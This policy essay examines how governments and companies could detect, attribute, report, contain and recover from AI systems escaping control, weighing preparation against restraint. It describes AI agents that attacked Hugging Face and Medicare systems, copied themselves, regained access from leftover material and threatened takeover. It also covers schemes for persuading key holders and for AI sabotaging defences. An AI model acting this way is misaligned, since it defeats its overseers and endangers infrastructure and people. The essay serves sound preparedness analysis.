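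A warning also has to lead to action. OpenAI's first alert, in June, did not stop its test. A year earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues had found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND, 2025). IST's levels could fill that gap if a government attached an action to each one.

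### Finding out whose it is

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, in which people who might have to respond to a loose AI system rehearsed doing so. RAND ran the same scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players in each two-hour session. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

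In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

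The players' choice of response depended on whom they blamed:

- **China.** They considered the attack an act of war, and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **An uncontrolled AI system.** They wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

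A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so misidentifying the culprit rules out the right response. Uncertainty was also dangerous in itself, since players said they would lean towards more aggressive action if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

They did find some measures, which they called "no-regret" responses, that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

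A simple example shows when such measures are enough. The table gives invented losses for three responses, where a lower number is better.

| Response | If China attacked | If an uncontrolled AI did it | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Only defend one's own networks | 40 | 50 | 45 |

With these numbers, defence alone is the best choice if the probability that China attacked is between about 33% and 71%. A government that knew from the start whether China had attacked could always choose the best response, which would reduce its average loss by 20, from 45 to 25. If each day of waiting added 5 to the loss, an investigation would be worth waiting for only if it took less than four days, whereas Hugging Face had to wait a week.

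Neither column covers the case in which a Chinese laboratory loses control of its own system. Investigators who trace the model to China might then raise their probability of a Chinese attack to 80%. Mobilising would appear to be the best response, with an expected loss of 36, when the right response is cooperation and mobilising would lead to a loss of 100. Knowing who built a system without knowing whether they meant to release it can therefore be worse than knowing nothing. The RAND players asked for evidence of both, but intent is much harder to establish from outside.

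RAND's *Cyber Surprise* exercises, from March 2026, feature a rival state that suddenly gains an advantage. The second half of Robot Insurgency had no such state to deter, although the players still wanted ways to discourage other states from exploiting the crisis. A government that had rehearsed only for a hostile state might make threats out of habit.

The exercises are better evidence of what officials would find difficult than of what they would do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. They had two hours and nothing at stake, and RAND told them who the attacker was after a week of game time. In a real crisis, officials might not find out that soon, or at all. RAND plans further runs in which players can identify the attacker faster, which should show whether better attribution changes the outcome.

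### Who decides, and who has to tell them

Authority is clear for the smallest measures. A victim can take its own servers offline without asking anyone, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Authority is much less clear for measures that affect many companies at once. The RAND players doubted that the US government could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems. They didn't know which of these to switch off first, or what the shutdown would do to the economy.

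Some suggested building physical off-switches into such machines. In two sessions, players worried about security and civil rights, reasonably, since an attacker might also find a way to use the switches. Foreign companies make many of the machines, so the government would also need their cooperation.

The United States has done more to protect its own networks than to settle these questions. An order of June 2026 directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian federal systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But much of the infrastructure an uncontrolled system might attack, or run on, belongs to companies. The RAND players noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks even to learn what the AI was doing.

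Officials would also have to decide what to ask of the public. Some players wanted citizens to help as they would in wartime civil defence, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment needed for the response. The two groups agreed only that the government should have a message ready.

Other exercises have exposed the same lack of preparation. In an April 2025 exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology gave participants unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" (*Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). European governments have started to practise too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues,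 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members.

Somani and colleagues recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. They wanted developers to write down when a problem should go to someone more senior, and to hold regular drills. They asked governments to consider making incident reports compulsory, protect whistleblowers, track computing resources and coordinate with other countries.

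OpenAI's late email to an Australian tip-off address supports the advice on escalation. Everyone involved could send or receive a warning, but they had not agreed who should get it or how quickly.

Compulsory reporting has advanced the most. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines. The last column of the table uses the earlier illustration, in which a system starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every two days.

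| Rule | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| California, most serious incidents | 15 days | About 180 |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1 or 2 |
| New York | 72 hours | About 3 |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 |
| EU code, serious security breach | 5 days | About 6 |

The shorter deadlines are fast enough to be useful if developers notice incidents quickly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice, and no reporting deadline could have helped during that time. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the Medicare intrusion injured nobody, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The reports go to public authorities, which still have to warn the victims.

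China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have also required operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within an hour, a shorter deadline than any of the Western ones. The Chinese government may therefore learn early about an escaped system that damages Chinese infrastructure. Other countries benefit only if Beijing tells them, and an accident at a military laboratory might never enter the ordinary reporting system.

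### The US–China channel

No reporting law obliges one government to warn another. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is meant to carry such warnings between the United States and China. Four days before the two governments announced it, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described an American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a channel through which each government should be able to quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

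The two sides' public texts are nearly identical except for one term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, and the Chinese State Council on one for "AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI". The difference probably reflects only Trump's dislike of the older term, "AI". But it would matter if officials argued about whether an ordinary program that had got loose was advanced enough to report.

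*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

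The usual comparison is with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs website, Soviet diplomats in Washington had been giving their urgent messages home to a telegraph runner, and the ambassador could only hope that he wouldn't stop on the way. The hotline solved this problem because leaders already had messages to send and lacked a quick way to send them.

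In the AI incidents of 2026, the delays came from noticing the incident and deciding to report it. A faster line between Washington and Beijing would not remove either delay by itself. Regular contact might make officials more willing to call, which is the best reason for the standing talks that Godek and Elmgren recommend in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They model these on the two countries' talks on military encounters at sea. They think such talks survive if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit.

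ABC News reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. This could be as useful as the AI channel, since a military command might be the first to notice an escaped system and might mistake it for an enemy.

A good warning would include when the incident began, which network addresses the system had used, what it could do and whether the builder could still stop it. None of this requires handing over model weights. Convincing the other side is harder, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message and call it an accident. The claim would be more believable if the sender's own networks were also being damaged, or if the sender shut down machines and the other side could observe the shutdown. The two governments could also agree beforehand not to treat a warning as an admission of guilt,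 so that a builder with reason to deny the incident would risk less by reporting it.

### Containing it locally

Most incidents call for measures that security teams already know.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking stolen credentials | Access through the accounts the system has taken | Access by other routes, and every copy already running | The victim |
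| Cutting off compute | Copies on known machines | Copies elsewhere | The cloud company or data-centre owner, sometimes a foreign government |
| Isolating infrastructure | Attacks on the isolated system from outside | The AI system itself, and anything it has already planted | The operator, or a government that can order it |

These measures are cheap and do limited damage if the alarm is false, but each deals with only part of the problem. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but say they may not be enough. They add that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

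A plan also has to account for where the model is running. If it still runs on the developer's machines, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, a victim can only block its traffic until the developer switches the model off. If it has copied its weights onto outside machines, defenders may be able to seize a copy and study it.

Seizing a copy of the system matters most when a rival built it, because a victim abroad may have only what the system left on the victim's servers, whereas a victim in the developer's own country can ask the developer for logs and test results. The RAND players wanted a team that could capture and analyse an unknown model within days. They noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies, and were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange to borrow the companies' experts. A country without leading AI companies has no such experts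 to borrow, so its best substitute may be an agreement with an ally that has them.

The other obstacle is that some copies may be running in a rival's territory. If 30% of an uncontrolled system's copies run on machines in a country that refuses to help, and everyone else removes all of theirs, the remaining 30% would grow back to the original number in about three and a half days, again assuming a two-day doubling time. Other countries could block traffic from the uncooperative one, but that would also cut off ordinary business and might miss some routes. They could disable the machines with a cyberattack, but the country that owned them would see an attack on its data centres while it was trying to understand a crisis of its own.

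This danger is greatest for countries that have threatened each other with sabotage. If the United States had announced that it would disable any Chinese bid for dominance, China could reasonably suspect that an offer to help shut down its data centres was a pretext. Agreeing in advance on who disables which machines would reduce that suspicion and let each government disable those on its own soil.

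### Vermeer's last resorts

Local measures could also fail if the system has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assumes a system that has done so, can keep running without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. None of the 2026 incidents came close to this. Vermeer considers three options that might work worldwide and that the United States could perhaps carry out alone at short notice.

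A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Vermeer thinks using one against a loose AI would make sense only if four conditions held. The pulse would have to disable the hardware that the AI needs, which is doubtful because buildings provide shielding, and nobody can be sure without trying. The United States would need enough weapons, and Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The damage would have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, who would lose power, computers and communications. And other nuclear states would have to not retaliate, although the operation would look like the start of a nuclear war.

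If each of the four conditions independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If defenders know where the important machines are, cutting the power to those sites would do less harm and carry less risk than the pulse.

**Shutting down the internet.** The aim would be to stop the system from copying itself further and its copies from working together. The internet has no central switch. One option would be to stop the largest network companies from passing traffic to one another, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another would be to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because American organisations run most of the directory's central servers, but other computers store copies of it, and a capable AI could use the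 numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would still leave satellites and private links.

Shutting down the internet would have severe side effects, because finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of factories and utilities depend on it. It would also leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to find and remove those copies without using the internet.

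**Specialised AI tools.** One kind of tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the uncontrolled system needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the system's copies. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are still speculative. A tool under tight human control may be too weak to defeat the escaped system, and giving it enough freedom to succeed may let it escape control too. A hunter/killer AI would have the advantage of running openly in large data centres, while the escaped system could use only the machines it managed to take over.

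Vermeer doesn't discuss how a rival would view such a tool. If the hunter entered Chinese computers without permission, Chinese defenders already under attack from one foreign AI system would find a second breaking into their networks, and they would probably fight both.

| Option | Chance of working | Main side effect | How a rival might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Very uncertain | Lasting damage to power and communications | As a nuclear first strike |
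| Internet shutdown | Partial at best | Disruption of essential services | As an attack on its economy |
| AI tools | Unknown, perhaps the best of the three | A second system that may escape control | As a cyberattack |

The paper concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI system that has spread worldwide. It also concludes that countries that have planned together could respond with many quick local actions, which would probably work better than drastic action by one country. Because there may be no way to stop such a system, it considers preventing the crisis all the more important.

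Vermeer studied only measures that one country could take alone, so the study's pessimistic conclusions apply mainly to acting alone. They are still discouraging for anyone facing a rival's system, because a government is most tempted to act alone when the country that built the system denies responsibility or refuses to help. That is also when an unexplained pulse, blackout or self-spreading program is most likely to provoke retaliation.

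In the RAND exercises, which Vermeer helped to run, players asked for ways to strike back at the AI, ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. On the evidence in Vermeer's study, they should focus on the milder options.

### Recovering

In the second half of Robot Insurgency, players in every session expected much of the country's infrastructure to be too badly compromised to repair in place. They wanted backups for restarting finance, food supply and health care. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. The backups and the communication channel both have to be set up before the crisis, and a backup that stays connected to the network is exposed to the same attacks as the original.

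Restoring a system too early can restart the incident. At the doubling rate used above, a single missed copy can become 1,024 again in 20 days. At OpenAI, later agents regained access using material that earlier ones had left behind. Recovery therefore includes replacing every credential the system might have seen, rebuilding machines from clean copies and searching for anything the system left behind.

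Victims may struggle to know when to stop looking for surviving copies. The developer could tell them how many copies it lost and which tools those copies carried, but a rival developer may not know or may not want to say. Without that information, victims can only compare findings and keep watching for longer than a surviving copy could plausibly stay quiet. A copy that one country misses can spread back to all the others, so even governments that would not cooperate during the emergency have a reason to exchange lists of infected machines afterward.

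## Restraint or preparation: what each buys

Backups, spare communication lines and a team that can analyse an unknown model must be in place before an AI system escapes. A government or company with limited money and staff may have to choose between building them and slowing AI development. Restraint lowers the chance that one developer causes a disaster, while preparation reduces the harm from a disaster no matter who causes it. Researchers at RAND have made much of the recent case for putting preparation first.

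### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In nuclear strategy, a missile force that can ride out an attack can still retaliate, so its owner doesn't have to fire at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They fear that states will race all-out, or even go to war, if they believe the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and get better at countering new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

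In *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger describes the Rideout strategy, which would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch foreign AI development for new military threats. The strategy would also harden, duplicate and disperse infrastructure, protect key staff and develop countermeasures. The blogger doubts Frelinger and Mueller's expectation that this would be relatively cheap, because it would use computing power less efficiently and take engineers away from other work.

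The blogger also sees a contradiction in the position of Rideout's supporters. They criticise MAIM's threats of sabotage for assuming that a government can tell when its rival is close to AGI, but their own intelligence centre would have to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. That is probably easier for weapons that need visible testing and deployment, but a cyberweapon needs little of either.

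Like Mueller, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects threats of sabotage. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States improves its intelligence on AI progress abroad and its ability to trace attacks.
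- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It disperses, conceals and defends its AI infrastructure, strengthens cybersecurity, trains the public and prepares essential services to keep running when some of their systems fail.

The last part is the most central. The first part, which Mazarr calls restraint, means refraining from attacks and from using AI to subjugate others. He isn't asking either country to develop AI more slowly.

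Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single advance would let one country disarm the other. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a critic of Cold War comparisons argues the opposite. If whoever is first gains a huge advantage, each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* somewhat supports Mazarr, since it treats an AI lead as worth little without a way to turn it into profit or military success. But the race would calm down only if both governments saw it that way.

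### Jackson's case for resilience

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from accidents. He borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated systems with little slack, parts will sometimes fail together in ways that nobody foresaw. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to power grids, markets and offices that already have this problem. Jackson therefore expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, and wants measures at every level:

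| Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Keep some money in an account no AI agent can reach, and report misbehaving AI |
| Companies | Limit how fast agents can act and what they can reach, log their actions and keep a way to stop them |
| Infrastructure operators | Preserve manual controls, and learn to shut off one customer's AI without closing a whole data centre |
| State and local governments | Rehearse AI incidents and settle who may cut off a building's power or network connection |
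| National governments | Clarify liability and insurance, prepare for epidemics and help workers whom AI displaces |

Most of these measures work even if nobody knows whose AI caused the trouble, as nobody did for about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. Jackson's list is therefore more useful against an escaped foreign system than Rideout's countermeasures, which are mainly for deterring other states.

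But preparation has its own coordination problem. A company that secures its network gains less if a careless supplier can still pass on an infection, so each company may wait for the others. Jackson points out that scholars had the same worry about infrastructure after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. They proposed that businesses act together, and he adds that governments could lead.

He also argues that resilience can help a country that loses the race to advanced AI. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. Accidents cost the winner 90 a year and the better-prepared runner-up 5% less, or 85.5. The winner nets 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. If the runner-up gets the technology three years after the winner, its accumulated gains still overtake the winner's within seven years of starting.

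The 5% saving is Jackson's illustration, but the other numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the winner lost only 20 a year to accidents, the runner-up would need 240 years to make up the same head start. Resilience can therefore decide the competition only if accidents destroy most of AI's value. In milder cases, it is better to think of resilience as insurance.

### Five developers with a 10% risk each

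The chance of a disaster rises with the number of developers who could cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The table shows how that chance changes if one developer halves its own risk, and if preparation instead stops half of all disasters, whoever causes them.

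| Measure | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 41% |
| One developer halves its own risk | 14.5% | 38% |
| Preparation stops half of all disasters | 9.75% | 23% |
| Both measures | 7.4% | 21% |
| Every developer halves its own risk | 9.75% | 23% |

If one of five developers holds back, the other four remain as dangerous as before, whereas preparation reduces the danger from all five. Mutual restraint would work as well as preparation if every developer halved its risk.

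But a company may be able to halve its own risk with a few decisions, whereas stopping half of all AI disasters would take work by governments and thousands of organisations, and nobody has shown that it can be done. It is fairer to compare one developer's restraint with preparation that reduces risk by the same amount. That preparation would have to stop about 25% of disasters if there are two developers, or 10% if there are five.

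### How the comparison could change

Rivals may respond to restraint. If the other four developers became more careful and each one's risk fell from 10% to 8%, the total risk would fall to 32% instead of 38%. But they might take more risk if they saw a chance to get ahead. If each one's risk rose above about 11.2%, everyone would be in more danger than before the one developer's restraint. No rival visibly slowed down in response to the pauses of 2026, so there isn't much evidence for either effect.

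The developers' risks may also have a common cause. Suppose all five use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make all their systems dangerous. The total risk is then only 10%, but one developer's restraint doesn't reduce it, because the other four would still release flawed systems. Preparation that worked half the time would cut the risk to 5%.

Defences that work against today's systems may fail against much stronger ones. If preparation stopped only 10% of disasters instead of half, the total with five developers would be back at 38%. The average also doesn't show which disasters the defences stop. Backups and better passwords help most with incidents a country could have survived anyway, so the disasters that get through may be the worst.

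Where people prepare also matters. If the United States hardens its hospitals and power grid, Australia's remain exposed, whereas a developer that makes its own system safer protects people in every country.

Restraint can also delay dangerous systems, giving everyone more time to prepare defences, and this can reduce risk more than one developer's extra care. Suppose defences will stop 30% of disasters by the time dangerous systems arrive, and each extra year of work would add 10 percentage points. With five developers, the total risk is then about 30%. A year's delay would lower it to 27%, while one developer halving its own risk without causing any delay would lower it to 28%.

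Short delays help very little. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would lower the total in this example by about 0.03 percentage points. Even a long delay helps only if people use it to build defences and no rival reaches the dangerous capability in the meantime.

Developers could also take more risk because they trust good defences, an effect called risk compensation. If every developer's risk rose from 10% to 15%, the total risk would be 32% instead of 23%. Each developer's risk would have to double to cancel the benefit of the defences completely.

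### Could defences hold against a superintelligence?

Vermeer found little promise in nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns as last resorts, but is more hopeful about defences built in advance. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, starts from limits that apply to any attacker. Some calculations take too long for any computer, a message can't reveal information it doesn't contain, and an AI system has to act through physical equipment.

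In one example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. When AIvan learns to find keys stored on computers, they move the keys offline. Later they shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt codes meant to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so AIvan can't work out which one Alice sent, however intelligent it is.

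AIvan could still try to trick someone who has the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker, and that several people can each hold part of a secret. Suppose AIvan needs three people to agree and has a 20% chance of persuading each. If their decisions are independent, each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 55%. But if each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, AIvan's overall chance of success is only about 1.6%.

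Detection therefore matters more to the defenders than how many people hold the secret. Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly describe the aim as making attacks costly, slow and visible. They don't claim that a perfect defence is possible, and they present their view as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Protecting one message is also much easier than protecting a country. Alice and Bob can choose inconvenient methods, but a hospital or water company needs to exchange information with many others all day. Isolation isn't foolproof either. Stuxnet, a worm written by human programmers, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection.

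*AI 2027*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, led to another version of this debate. In one of its endings, superhuman AI kills everyone by 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He considered the tools such an AI might use, including biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and concluded that the AI's victory was "far from a slam dunk" because people could build defences against each of them.

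A reader who discussed *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can list. The reader also noted that advanced AI would design the defences, so if all the best systems were working together against people, they could produce poor defences or none.

The second objection is stronger, but it depends on systems from different developers cooperating. OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other in the attack on Hugging Face, but they came from one company and shared an assignment, so the attack is weak evidence of what rival companies' systems would do. Having several capable developers may therefore make defence easier, because a defender could use one company's AI to check another's, although more developers also means more chances of an accident.

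MIRI's researchers doubt that any defence would be enough. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. One of their reasons is that AI doesn't stop improving when it reaches human level. In one year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can practise it millions of times, whereas an attack on a country also depends on equipment, materials and experiments that take time. Those limits would slow a superintelligence, though nobody knows whether they would slow it enough.

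Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If nobody slows down, he puts the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three. If he is right, there isn't time to rebuild much infrastructure.

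The evidence that hardening works is best for systems at about today's level. For example, the exposed keys and login details that let agents into Australian government systems would have been easy to remove. This doesn't show that hardening would work against superintelligence, but doubt about that is a poor reason to leave keys exposed.

### When preparation helps restraint, and when it gets in the way

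Many researchers treat preparation and restraint as complements. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a crucial complement to limiting what AI models can do. Jackson also warns against reading his paper as an argument against prevention. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that people and AI can coexist well only if relations between rival powers are stable enough for them to build the necessary institutions. That stability would come partly from agreements and partly from being hard to attack.

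In the table of five developers, restraint and preparation substitute only weakly for each other. One developer's restraint lowers the total risk by 3.3 percentage points without preparation but by only 2 points with it, because the defences would have stopped some of the same disasters. That overlap is small compared with the value of extra time. Resilience also makes restraint easier, because being cheated is less dangerous.

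Some forms of preparation conflict with mutual restraint. Mazarr wants to conceal and disperse parts of the American AI system so that a first strike can't destroy it, but inspectors checking a treaty would need to know where those parts were. The AI Futures Project's Plan A conflicts even more with such protection. It deliberately keeps data centres open to destruction in case the deal fails, so a government following it couldn't also harden them against every attack.

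Dispersal could also alarm a rival. The anonymous blogger suggests that China might see Rideout as preparation for a confrontation. Hidden data centres and military countermeasures are more likely to give that impression than hospital backups or manual controls at a waterworks. A country that wants to prepare without making an agreement less likely should therefore start with civilian services.

Restraint can weaken preparation too. The Substack post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival's superior AI only for a while, and that without comparable AI the country could not improve its defences fast enough. This is an argument against giving up frontier AI while rivals continue. It is a much weaker argument against a short delay, or against pacing that leaves a country with enough capable AI to defend itself.

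### Which mix suits which beliefs

The best mix depends on how large the leader's share of the danger is, how many rivals there are and how well defences work. The next table extends the illustration to show how many percentage points each measure removes from the total risk. In the last row, the leader is so far ahead that its own risk is 30%, while the other four developers have 5% each.

| Situation | Leader halves its own risk | Weak defences stop 10% of disasters | Strong defences stop 50% |
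|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers | 4.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Five equal developers | 3.3 | 3.4 | 18.3 |
| Five developers, one far ahead | 12.2 | 3.7 | 19.8 |

Someone who thinks one developer is far ahead should put more weight on that developer's restraint, because that developer controls much of the danger and can slow down without immediately being overtaken. If Parrack is right about compute, the United States is in this position, but only if all its leading companies slow down together.

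If a company has many close rivals and leads last only weeks, pausing alone removes little risk and gains little time. The company then does better to spend its money on preparation, which works even if no rival does the same and becomes more valuable with each new developer. It can still support common rules, since restraint by every developer would help as much as strong defences.

Restraint and preparation work well together if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects. Slowing development gives hospitals, utilities and software companies more time to repair weaknesses before stronger systems arrive. The case for a pause is weaker if nobody has funded the repairs.

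Anyone who agrees with MIRI that defences will eventually fail should still want protection against the weaker systems that come first. But on that view, no amount of strengthening defences would make superintelligence safe to build, so the main effort should go into a verified agreement not to build it. If such an agreement is impossible, preparation may be the only option left, even if it is unlikely to work.

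Governments have to act before they know which of these beliefs is right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", which would have the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The strategy includes plans for responding to crises and ways to verify agreements. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

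Better security for model weights and research secrets is a good early step under most of these beliefs. It preserves the lead that a careful developer needs to slow down, and makes it harder for a thief to release a dangerous system. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause improvements to their training methods until they have that security, so that a rival cannot steal a superintelligence while the companies are still learning to control it.
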